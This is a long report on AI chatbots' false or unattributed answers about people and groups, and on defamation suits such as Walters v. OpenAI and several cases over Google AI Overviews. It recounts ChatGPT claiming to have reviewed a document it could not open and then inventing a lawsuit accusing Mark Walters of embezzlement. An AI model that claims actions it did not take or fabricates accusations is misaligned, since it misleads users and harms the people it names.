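*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) describes a smaller experiment, in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM were given up to 300 documents about the American dispute over banning TikTok and asked the kinds of question a reporter might ask. Twelve of the 40 answers contained something the documents did not support. The tools more often added confident descriptions of a document's purpose, or presented someone's opinion as a general truth, than invented names or numbers, which was rare. In one case, a senator's view at a hearing was restated as fact about TikTok's dangers. Some answers said "is seen as" without saying by whom. One researcher did all the checking and the documents covered one topic, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of error than of their frequency.

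### When the sources disagree

A model may also receive sources that contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 25% of questions returned contradictory evidence, even when the question was clear.

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) tested how models answer when two Wikipedia passages contradict each other. Wikipedia's editors tag conflicting passages, but people who prepare the encyclopedia as training data typically remove the tags, so models learn from both passages without the warning. Hou's team examined 261 tags, confirmed 130 and wrote 253 questions, each with two passages that give different answers. One question is how many monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, which Wikipedia gave as both two and three. To count as correct, a response had to report both answers and prefer neither.

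The researchers graded five models by hand on 48 of the questions. Given only one passage, the models answered correctly 83% to 98% of the time. With both passages, they were fully correct 2% to 10% of the time, and most of the other answers gave just one figure or favoured one. An instruction to watch for contradictions raised the share of fully correct answers from 10% to 44% for Meta's Llama 3 70B, but only from 6% to 10% for GPT-4. With the instruction, Llama 3 was still fully correct only 18% of the time when the conflict was implicit, such as when it had to subtract the deaths on a ship from the number aboard to find that two survivor counts disagreed.

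*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) examined what makes a model choose one side. The study paired web passages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and made models from the same period answer yes or no. The models tended to side with the passage whose wording was closest to the question. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone had little effect or made a passage slightly less convincing, while adding an opening line that said the text was about the question helped considerably. A model might therefore have favored a blog post titled "Is Edda Marlowe an extremist?" over a long, well-sourced article that dealt with the question in passing.

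Wan and colleagues did not tell the models who had published each passage. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested the effect of naming a source on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers wrote pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, organisation or other subject, then credited each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. Eleven of the models favoured tables credited to agencies and newspapers over those credited to individuals.

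Repetition could reverse that preference. When a social media user's table appeared twice and a government agency's appeared once, all 13 models favoured the user's version, even though both copies came from the same person. When a single table named two social media users as its sources, the models still favoured the government version, so repeating the text mattered more than the number of sources named. Instructing the models to ignore mere repetition helped, but usually not enough. The models had to choose between tables without step-by-step reasoning, so a current search product may behave differently. If it behaves the same way, it could favour a false claim about Marlowe that several websites had copied from one another over a correction on one official page.

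Liu and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on a more realistic task. They asked GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and the open model Qwen3-32B to write three-paragraph reports on 100 contentious questions, using conflicting web passages. Software split the reports into single claims and compared each with every passage. About half the claims were supported by some passages and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute information and point out conflicts barely changed that share, which fell from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4 mini and rose from 54% to 56% for Qwen3.

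However, the researchers acknowledge that the scoring may be unfair to careful reports. If a report gives one source's view and then another's, the software can count two one-sided claims where a reader would see a balanced account. The result is therefore weak evidence that instructions to attribute claims don't work.

### Neutral wording and political subjects

A model given Wikipedia's neutrality rule will not necessarily apply it as Wikipedia's editors do. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) took sentences that editors had rewritten for neutrality between 2004 and 2019 and asked three models whether each version was biased. The best result was 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and supplying the policy or examples of past decisions hardly helped. ChatGPT 3.5 called too many sentences biased, and Mistral-Medium too few.

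GPT-4 was better at rewriting. It removed 79% of the words the editors had removed, but also made many changes they had not. Paid online raters still considered its versions more neutral than the editors' 70% of the time, perhaps partly because the prose was smoother. An answer can therefore seem neutral to the public without closely following Wikipedia's rule. The test covered only the wording of sentences, not whether a passage gave each view its proper weight.

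Those models are now old, and newer tests have looked at whole answers about politics. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, as did almost 52% of Grok's. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. The researchers' headline figure, that 90% of election answers failed, counts any failure of accuracy, bias or source selection, so one poor source could fail an otherwise sound answer.

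Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked people whether they approved of chatbot answers instead of assuming a correct midpoint. He defines a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from people on opposing sides, and about equally from each. In a study of 20 controversial issues with 7,434 participants, default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, but Grok's did not. Neither test reports how often a chatbot applied a disputed label to a named person or organisation without attributing it, the figure that would matter most to Marlowe.

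### The NewsGuard audit

An answer can also name its source correctly but leave out what a reader most needs to know about it. Before the 2026 American midterm elections, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked seven chatbots election questions connected to twelve partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. NewsGuard's own analysts wrote the audit, which *Politico* published on 25 September.

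Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site. A reader might see a claim credited to The Alaska Independent without learning that American Independent Media was behind the site. The reader could also confuse it with the Juneau Independent, an unconnected local news outlet.

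ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. Copilot and Perplexity were both at 54.2%, Claude at 50%, Gemini at 41.7% and Meta AI at 37.5%. These percentages imply 24 answers from each chatbot, so one answer changes a score by about four points and the order of the middle five means little. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, which may explain some of the gap.

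NewsGuard chose questions that involved the twelve sites, so the 48.2% figure is not an estimate for election answers in general. NewsGuard also sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, which gives it a reason to publicise missing labels. However, anyone with the answers could check whether they labelled a site partisan.

Reporting by the American broadcaster NPR gives some independent support to the finding about ChatGPT. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's answers drew on sites of unknown origin aimed at key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Chatbots may still be no worse than the search results they replace. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reported that chatbots failed less often than search engines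 in a test NPR ran with NewsGuard, and that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely the same rates as ordinary search links.

### When a label counts as a statement of fact

A chatbot that calls Northfold extremist may mislead its readers without giving the charity a legal claim. The main US case on the boundary between fact and opinion is *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1990. A newspaper columnist had written that Michael Milkovich, a high-school wrestling coach, lied under oath at a hearing about a brawl at a match. The Ohio courts treated the column as protected opinion.

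The Supreme Court disagreed. It declined to create a separate constitutional protection for everything called opinion, because "In my opinion, Jones is a liar" still implies that the speaker knows of facts that make Jones a liar. The test is whether a reasonable reader would understand the statement to assert or imply a fact that evidence could prove false. An accusation of perjury met this test. Insults and exaggerations that nobody would take literally remain protected.

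Political labels often fail the test because people use them so loosely. In *Buckley v. Littell* (1976), a federal appeals court held that calling the conservative writer William F. Buckley a "fascist" was too imprecise to be a statement of fact, but it upheld his claim over a passage that accused him of lying about people in print. Calling someone a "white nationalist" as a judgment on their published views will usually be opinion too, but it can imply provable facts if the answer adds that the person belongs to a named organisation or took part in a particular attack. In *La Liberte v. Reid* (2020), a federal appeals court let a woman sue the broadcaster Joy Reid over posts that accused the woman of screaming racist abuse at a boy, which witnesses could confirm or refute.

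Courts have not fully settled whether the label "hate group" can be proved false. Coral Ridge Ministries, a Christian broadcaster, sued the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation that publishes a list of such groups. In 2019 a federal judge in Alabama dismissed the suit, partly because the term has no single accepted meaning and so could not be proved false. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021 because Coral Ridge had not plausibly alleged actual malice, so the court did not have to decide whether the label was provable. The founder of the Dustin Inman Society, which campaigns against illegal immigration, brought a similar suit, and in 2023 another judge in the same Alabama court let it proceed.

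A writer who accurately states the facts behind a label is usually safer from a defamation claim than one who gives only the label, because readers can see what the judgment rests on. For example, "Northfold is extremist because it invited these two speakers" gives the whole basis for the opinion, while "Northfold is an extremist charity" may suggest that the writer knows something worse. A chatbot summary that leaves out the two speakers could therefore turn a protected opinion into a statement that implies undisclosed facts. Whether the chatbot's developer is liable for that statement is a separate question.

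### Members of a group and the organisation itself

If a chatbot answered that charity directors are thieves, Marlowe could not sue, because nobody would take the statement to be about her in particular. American courts make an exception when a group is so small that readers would apply the accusation to each member. They rarely do so for groups of more than about 25, though there is no fixed limit. *Neiman-Marcus v. Lait* (1952) concerned a book that made sexual accusations about a department store's employees. The court allowed a claim by 15 of the store's 25 salesmen but dismissed one by 30 of its 382 saleswomen. In 2017 an appeals court let members of a university fraternity sue *Rolling Stone* over an article about an alleged gang rape, although the fraternity had about 50 members.

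An organisation can sue in its own name because it has its own reputation, which donors, customers and banks rely on. Northfold could sue if a chatbot falsely stated that it financed violence. Its employees and donors generally could not, unless the answer also referred to them. Marlowe, its director, might be able to sue if readers would understand that only the director could have approved the payments.

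A false claim about a religion, an ethnic group or a loose political movement may harm far more people than one about a charity, but such groups usually have no legal body that can sue for all their members. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), the Supreme Court upheld a criminal conviction over a leaflet that attacked Black Americans as a group. The Court has never formally overruled the decision, but its later free-speech rulings leave prosecutors little room to rely on it. Correcting false statements about such groups therefore depends mostly on chatbot developers and the people who write the sources.

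### What a good answer does with a contested label

One view is that a chatbot should use the description that prevails in reliable sources. If historians and newspapers of different political leanings all describe a group as white nationalist, and the group openly campaigns for a whites-only state, then writing "critics call it white nationalist" makes an established description sound like a partisan insult. Wikipedia's policy warns editors against stating facts as opinions, as well as opinions as facts. Almost every organisation objects to unflattering labels, so a chatbot that gave each objection equal space would reward groups for complaining.

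That last point is the charge of false balance, which means giving a fringe or self-serving view the same standing as a well-supported one. Some technical methods could encourage it. Liu and colleagues' score counts every document equally, so if a conspiracy site contradicts a court record, the answer is supposed to acknowledge the conflict. When they gave the detected conflicts to four models, all four became more accurate on a test of common misconceptions, by up to about four percentage points. But one model, which had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it.

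The opposing view is that a chatbot should say who uses the label and what the other side objects to. The sources behind a prevailing description may share a political slant, as Wikipedia's critics allege, or may have copied one another. If a chatbot repeats their word as its own, readers lose the information they would need to notice this. Attribution lets readers check the source, and people who would never call Northfold "extremist" can still accept that the Tolland Project did.

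Stray provides some evidence that such answers are possible. On all 20 issues in his study, an AI answer could win high approval from both sides, even though they disagreed strongly about the issue. His questions were about issues, though, and an organisation's supporters may be less forgiving about its name. High approval also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because an answer might please both sides by leaving out a fact that embarrasses one of them.

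The choice should depend on why people dispute the label. If they accept the facts about a group and disagree only about the word, stating the facts is more useful than repeating the label or the objection to it. An answer about Northfold could say that the Tolland Project listed it as extremist from 2021 to 2023 because of two conference speakers, and that Northfold said they did not speak for it. This is longer than "an extremist charity", but it lets readers judge the label for themselves. If a group openly embraces the label, using it is shorter and more accurate.

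## Whether readers take the answer as fact

A false answer about Edda Marlowe damages her reputation only if someone who reads it takes it seriously. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the first American AI defamation suit to end in a detailed ruling, the only reader was a journalist who knew Walters and had access to the true facts. The court decided that the journalist had not believed the answer and could not reasonably have believed it. In two later suits against Google, a customer and a concert organiser allegedly acted on what they read.

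### What ChatGPT told Fred Riehl

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes about gun rights. Fred Riehl, a friend of his for more than ten years, edits the gun-rights site AmmoLand.com and in 2023 sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, an advocacy group. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued Washington state's attorney general over an investigation of the foundation. Riehl received a press release that linked to the complaint and asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) uses his ChatGPT logs to reconstruct what happened next.

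Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, which ChatGPT summarised accurately. He then opened a new conversation and supplied only its web address. The version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection, and ChatGPT replied that it could not read or retrieve documents. When Riehl entered the address again, ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document, and described allegations of embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of the foundation. When he tried a third time, ChatGPT named the defendant as Mark Walters.

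Walters had never held either post, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. ChatGPT added more detail as Riehl asked for it, and eventually produced the full text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a case that does not exist. In the invented complaint, the foundation's founder, Alan Gottlieb, accused Walters of taking the foundation's money and falsifying its records. Riehl looked up the case number and found it belonged to an unrelated case.

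Riehl also searched online for any such accusation against Walters and found nothing. He then called Gottlieb, who told him that the story was "completely made up, crazy, never happened". About 90 minutes after the answer appeared, Riehl knew it was false, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters each entered the same prompts word for word, and ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation.

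### What Riehl had been told, and what he believed

OpenAI had warned Riehl about errors several times. Users saw a notice when they signed up or logged in, and a line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl accepted the terms of use in January 2023 and again when he bought a subscription on 3 May, and they advised him to evaluate the accuracy of any output. He also knew from his own use that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional" answers.

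Those warnings applied to every answer, but Riehl also received two about this particular request. ChatGPT told him that it could not open the link, and later that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the foundation sued. The second warning came only when he asked for news reports about the case, after ChatGPT had already named Walters, so a reader who stopped at the accusation would not have seen it.

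The two sides disagreed about what Riehl believed. OpenAI argued that he was sceptical throughout and immediately recognised the summary as wrong. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoted other parts of Riehl's testimony, in which he called the statements "very convincing" and said of one stage in the conversation, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl's business partner thought the accusation could be true and suggested ringing Gottlieb. Riehl had also not believed the warning about internet access, because ChatGPT then claimed to have read the document.

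The two accounts are compatible. Riehl could see at once that ChatGPT was not describing the foundation's lawsuit against the attorney general, but he was less sure that no other lawsuit existed. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that he had at one point suspected ChatGPT of finding one in non-public files, but argued that no reasonable user would have thought so. Even so, Riehl seems to have suspected an old friend of theft for part of that hour and a half, although he was well informed, sceptical and had the real complaint.

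### The three grounds of the ruling

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia on 5 June 2023. In January 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case, without giving reasons. On 19 May 2025, however, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Cason gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

The first was that the answer did not communicate a defamatory meaning. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as stating actual facts about Walters, and separately that Riehl had not believed it. In the passage quoted on Eric Goldman's blog, the court reasoned that a user with Riehl's experience, given the same warnings, would not have believed the answer "without attempting to verify it". Most of the supporting facts are particular to Riehl, including the press release,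 the failed link and his knowledge of who ran the foundation's finances. Only the general warnings would easily apply to another user.

The second ground was **fault**. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and he had not rebutted OpenAI's expert, who testified that no company had eliminated such errors. Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent in itself because OpenAI knew that it would invent things. Cason rejected this because it would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful the company had been. That reasoning does not depend on Riehl, so other developers can use it against anyone who makes the same argument. It would be less useful against a claimant who could show that a specific safeguard, such as Volokh's check on quotations, was practical and that the developer had left it out.

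According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, Cason also found that Walters was at least a limited public figure on gun rights, so Walters had to prove actual malice as well. Walters had objected that no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation existed until ChatGPT made one up. He compared the case to the Enron scandal, which was a controversy about fraud rather than energy trading, even though Enron traded energy. His objection failed. If a chatbot invents a scandal in the field a person is known for, a court may therefore treat it as part of a debate that the person chose to join.

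The third ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He had agreed under questioning that he was not claiming to have been harmed, and he had told friends that the media attention from the suit was huge. A false accusation of a crime normally allows a court to presume harm, but Cason held that Walters's admission rebutted that presumption. Walters also could not get punitive damages, because Georgia law requires a claimant to request a correction first and he had not done so. He argued that a request would have been pointless once Riehl knew the truth. This ground will matter little in other cases, since few claimants will concede that they were not harmed.

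Other courts do not have to follow a Georgia trial judge's ruling. Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, considers the facts of the case unlikely to recur and lists situations the ruling does not cover, such as when many people receive the answer, a reader believes it, or the developer already knows of the complaint.

Walters would probably have lost in England too, but for a different reason. English law requires a claimant to show serious harm, which is hard to do when the only reader did not believe the statement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Tedone adds that Cason did not set a general test of what a "reasonable AI user" would think. She suggests that as people come to trust AI answers more, courts may find it harder to assume that users read them sceptically.

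Goldman thinks Walters should have dropped the suit as soon as he admitted that he had suffered no damage. He concludes from the case that an answer may be less likely to count as defamatory if the person asking knows that AI systems make things up. He also concludes that a developer is not automatically liable when its model invents things, and that taking steps against such errors seems to rule out actual malice. He expects these suits to be expensive because the parties will argue over what the industry's standards are and whether a developer should have gone beyond them.

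His reading of malice may be too broad for cases in which someone has complained. If a company knew of a specific false statement and left it in place, its general efforts to reduce errors are a weak defence. OpenAI did not know of the error in this case, because Walters did not report it before he sued.

### A warning that applies to every answer

Google's argument about warnings is broader than OpenAI's, because it concerns the general public instead of one experienced user. In James Keene's case, Google argued that the disclaimer stops ordinary users from taking an AI Overview as fact, and that they can check the links. The Munich court rejected a similar argument, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. The Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) left the effect of disclaimers undecided until there is evidence about them.

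The main objection is that a warning attached to every answer doesn't help the reader tell which answers are wrong. Suppose Overviews are right about nine times in ten, as the *New York Times* analysis found for its test questions, and a reader takes the warning seriously. She will then think the answer about Marlowe's prison sentence has roughly a 90% chance of being right, so it would still be sensible to believe it. The warning has made her a little less certain, but it has given her no more reason to doubt this answer than the one she got about train times.

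Hedging within a statement is different because readers can see exactly what to check, as in "Marlowe may have been the defendant, but the report does not say which Edda Marlowe it means". An Overview that Keene describes in his amended complaint had no such qualification. Bot Mutiny reports his allegation that Google answered a question about his net worth by saying his name belonged to "a criminal, not a celebrity".

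The lawyers in *Walters* argued over the same distinction. OpenAI cited rulings in which cautious language had protected the speaker, and Walters replied that most of them concerned opinions, predictions or advice. In one, a charity watchdog had only advised caution in dealing with an organisation. In another, the speaker had predicted that an audit "should prove" fraud. The second ruling helps OpenAI more than Walters allowed, because by OpenAI's account the document also carried a general disclaimer about its accuracy. But its readers could see that the accusation was a prediction, whereas ChatGPT presented the embezzlement as an allegation in a real complaint.

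Walters also relied on a Georgia precedent under which calling a book a novel does not protect its author if readers would reasonably understand a passage as describing a real person. He thought ChatGPT had an even weaker claim to protection, because OpenAI's own expert had described it as a research tool, and people use research tools to find facts. He warned that libel law would be very different if including many disclaimers were enough to avoid liability. Goldman has no sympathy for the suit but sees the same consequence.

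A plaintiff can also use a company's warnings against it. Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". He argued that its warnings proved it knew it was spreading falsehoods, and noted that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone on Earth did. Cason instead treated the warnings as evidence of care. That seems the better view of a general warning, because OpenAI can know that some answers will be wrong without knowing that a particular one is. But a warning too general to show that OpenAI knew about an error is also too general to have alerted a reader to it, which weakens the warning as a defence.

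### How often people follow the links

Google's second point, that users can check the sources, depends on how many do. The best figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), the study that also counted links to Wikipedia. It tracked Americans' browsing in March 2025 through software they had agreed to install. Pew repeated their searches in April to see what the results pages contained, and found AI summaries on 12,593 of the pages, or 18%. It then looked at which page each person had visited next.

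| What the user did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Readers had links to click, since 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. At a click rate of 1%, about ten of every thousand people who saw the Overview about Marlowe's prison sentence would open one of its sources. Some of those ten might become more convinced that the Overview was right, because one of the links leads to a real court report about a woman called Edda Marlowe.

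Pew's method has some weaknesses. A summary can change from day to day, so the April pages may not match what people saw in March. Pew recorded only the first three links in each summary and would have missed clicks on the rest. But when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, it counted the click as coming from the summary. Correcting these problems could change the 1% figure somewhat, but probably not enough to show that checking is common.

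The comparison between 8% and 15% is less reliable. Google showed summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word and 53% of searches of ten words or more, but only 8% of one- or two-word searches. People who ask a full question may want only a short answer, while someone who types "Facebook" wants to reach a website. Part of the difference could therefore come from the kind of search rather than the summary.

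A missing click does not prove that someone believed the summary. They may have ignored it, known the answer already or searched again in different words. Pew counted a session as over when someone left the browser for at least five seconds, so a person who stopped to phone a friend would look the same as one who accepted the answer. Riehl's most useful check was such a call. Pew also did not separate searches about people, and a shocking claim about someone the reader knows might prompt more checking than a question about the weather.

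The figures are still a serious problem for the argument that providing links corrects false answers. They fit well with Judge Durkin's assumption in Keene's case that many users would never open the Wikipedia article. He also assumed that a link makes readers trust the answer more, but click counts cannot test this because they do not measure readers' confidence.

### Wolf River Electric's cancelled contracts

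Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor with about 200 employees in Isanti, Minnesota, says it lost customers because of false answers from Google. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Former customers reportedly said they had searched for the company on Google and read that it had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued it. Lambert quotes different wording from the complaint, in which the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General".

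The accounts differ on whether the Overview described a settled lawsuit or a current one, so customers may have seen different versions. That would make it harder to establish how many people read a false statement and exactly what it was. Tedone expects the same difficulty in English cases. Wolf River also says that Google cited numerous sources, none of which contained the accusation.

The most detailed allegation concerns a customer who contacted Wolf River on 5 March 2025, worried about what Google had reported. The chief executive assured the customer that the report was false, but the customer still cancelled a $150,000 contract, according to the complaint quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Volokh thinks the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River does not appear to be a public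 figure and seems to have evidence of real financial loss.

The company's claimed total is harder to assess. In March 2025 it put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and by June it estimated damages of roughly $110 million to $210 million. To recover that much, it would have to show that the Overviews led to many lost sales, and customers also cancel solar contracts for other reasons, including cost.

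Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court in June. On 9 January 2026 a federal judge, Jeffrey Bryan, sent it back because Google had moved it too late. Google had 30 days to do so after learning that more than $75,000 was at stake, and it had received the letter claiming $24.7 million on 14 March. Bryan did not rule on whether the Overviews were defamatory.

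### Ashley MacIsaac's concert

In December 2025, Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, was due to play for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. CKOM reports that the First Nation confronted him with an AI Overview about his supposed criminal record and then cancelled the concert. According to MacIsaac, the Overview listed him as having convictions for sexual assault, internet luring involving a child, and assault causing bodily harm. Godin explains in *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation* that the information was about another person, from Newfoundland. The First Nation later apologised to MacIsaac publicly.

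Members of the community made the complaints that led to the cancellation, according to National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026). People who read an answer pass it on, so a single answer can influence a decision even if not everyone involved has looked it up. The accusation may then reach them without the Overview's warning and links.

MacIsaac filed his claim in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026 and is seeking $1.5 million. The *National Post* article of 4 May describes a newly filed suit and reports no ruling on whether Google is liable. The First Nation's apology somewhat supports his account of the cancellation, because it had no obvious reason to apologise if the false information played no part in its decision.

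### Acting on a suspicion

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often people believe false answers. Someone who reads that Marlowe went to prison, finds it implausible and hires her gives her no reason to sue. She may never hear about the people who believe it and decide against hiring her, so those cases may not lead to lawsuits either. Wolf River learned why customers had left only because some of them told the company.

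The two suits do suggest that an answer can do harm even when the reader is not sure it is true. Wolf River's customer had a denial from the chief executive, and the only evidence against it was the Overview. But like the patients in Volokh's example, a customer who can easily go elsewhere does not need to be certain. Even a one-in-five chance that the company misleads people might be reason enough to cancel. The organisers of a community concert might be still more cautious about an accusation involving a child. Warning such readers that the answer may be wrong does not help much, because a real possibility that it is right is enough to put them off.

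Riehl had good reason to check the answer, because he was a friend of the accused man and might write a story, and he could ring the founder of the organisation concerned. A person choosing between charities has none of these advantages when an Overview describes Marlowe as a convicted fraudster. To check, they would have to open several pages and notice that two women share a name. Pew's figures suggest that few such people would open the sources, though they do not measure how many would believe the answer.

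## Whether the answer counts as the developer's own statement

If a reader believes the false answer about Edda Marlowe's prison sentence, Marlowe's claim against the developer depends largely on whether the law treats the answer as the developer's own statement. Many countries protect companies that carry other people's words, a protection lawyers call intermediary immunity. When someone lies about Marlowe on Facebook, for example, American law generally holds the author responsible, not Facebook. AI developers would gain a lot from this immunity if courts saw an answer as other people's material in a new form. Most German courts that have ruled on false AI answers have rejected that view, and American courts have not decided.

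### Section 230

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider", as quoted by Reason. The word "another" limits the protection to information that comes from someone other than the service. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so one statement can have several providers. A service that helped develop a falsehood is not protected just because someone else supplied the first draft.

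Lawfare illustrates the difficulty with Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. If a user posts a fake image, X is hosting someone else's content, but if Grok then answers that the image is genuine, the platform's own system has produced the misleading statement.

The argument that Section 230 covers AI answers begins with neutral tools, meaning automated features that handle all content alike. *The Pipe Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that courts have protected such features. It draws on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court found Twitter not liable over an algorithm that recommended Islamic State material, and likens the algorithm to a delivery pipe. The case helps AI developers less than it seems to, because it was about whether Twitter had aided terrorists, not about Section 230, and because other people had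 written every post that Twitter recommended.

*O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) is a better precedent for them. Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name and found a Google result that showed the words "indecency with a child" just before his name. The words came from a different case, listed next to his in a legal publication, and Google's software had shortened the text so that the two cases ran together. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google. The false impression was much like the one about Marlowe and the bookkeeper. But every word in O'Kroley's result came from the page, while no page contains the sentence "Edda Marlowe, the director of Northfold Relief, served two years in prison".

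Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks it doesn't cover AI answers. Magzter's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that he told the *Washington Post* in 2023 that a service is protected only if it played no part in creating the content. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* recounts that Justice Neil Gorsuch took a similar view at a Supreme Court hearing that year. He said that AI generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking or digesting existing content. This was only a remark, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

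Lower courts often ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court said that a website stays protected if it corrects spelling or trims a post for length, but loses protection if it deletes the word "not" from a message that somebody "did not steal the artwork". AI systems do both kinds of editing, so under this test a service could be protected for one answer and liable for another.

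Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* predicts that AI companies will say chatbots merely "remix" what they found in training data. It argues that this defence should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the falsehood had never existed in any form. Marlowe would find that hard to prove for an answer from recall, because she cannot search the training data. She might not have to, since the party that relies on Section 230 normally has to show that it applies. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a suit over a republished article. The court refused immunity because the defendant, Chabot, had not established it on the limited evidence available, and added that nobody who "contributes to and shapes" content is immune. Goldman calls this exception illogical, and it would be very unfavourable to AI developers.

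*Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, US courts had yet to decide whether a generative model creates its output or only hosts other people's content. OpenAI won *Walters* on ordinary principles of fault and damages, as Quinn Emanuel notes, and Judge Durkin's ruling in Keene's case depended on how readers would understand the Overview. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports signs that courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a defendant seeks early dismissal.

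Section 230 may also protect companies less than it used to, even those it covers. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that it is a defence against liability but does not prevent a lawsuit. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* that this removes its main benefit, which was to end weak cases before they became expensive.

### The Munich judgment

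The fullest ruling on whether an AI answer is the developer's own statement comes from the Munich case about the two publishers, LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May (case number 26 O 869/26). One publisher owns twelve imprints and runs an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The other belongs to the same group and publishes mainly books and magazines on technology and history.

When someone typed the shop's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". On 20 January 2026, that search produced an Overview that began by answering yes, the company was known for dubious business practices. On 26 January, the same search produced a different text, which began by confirming that there were indications of scams. Both texts linked the publishers to firms they had no connection with, and both cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. The publishers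 complained on 2 February, but a search on 10 February still produced a text with similar main points.

Google mainly argued that it ran a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information, and so had to act only if someone pointed out an obvious violation. It said the complaint had not done so, because Google could not know whether the publishers had links to the other firms. It also submitted customer reviews and forum posts complaining of unjustified payment reminders, missing deliveries and name changes, as evidence that the Overviews had a basis in real web pages. Finally, it argued that the disputed texts had disappeared after a machine-learning update, so the court had nothing left to forbid.

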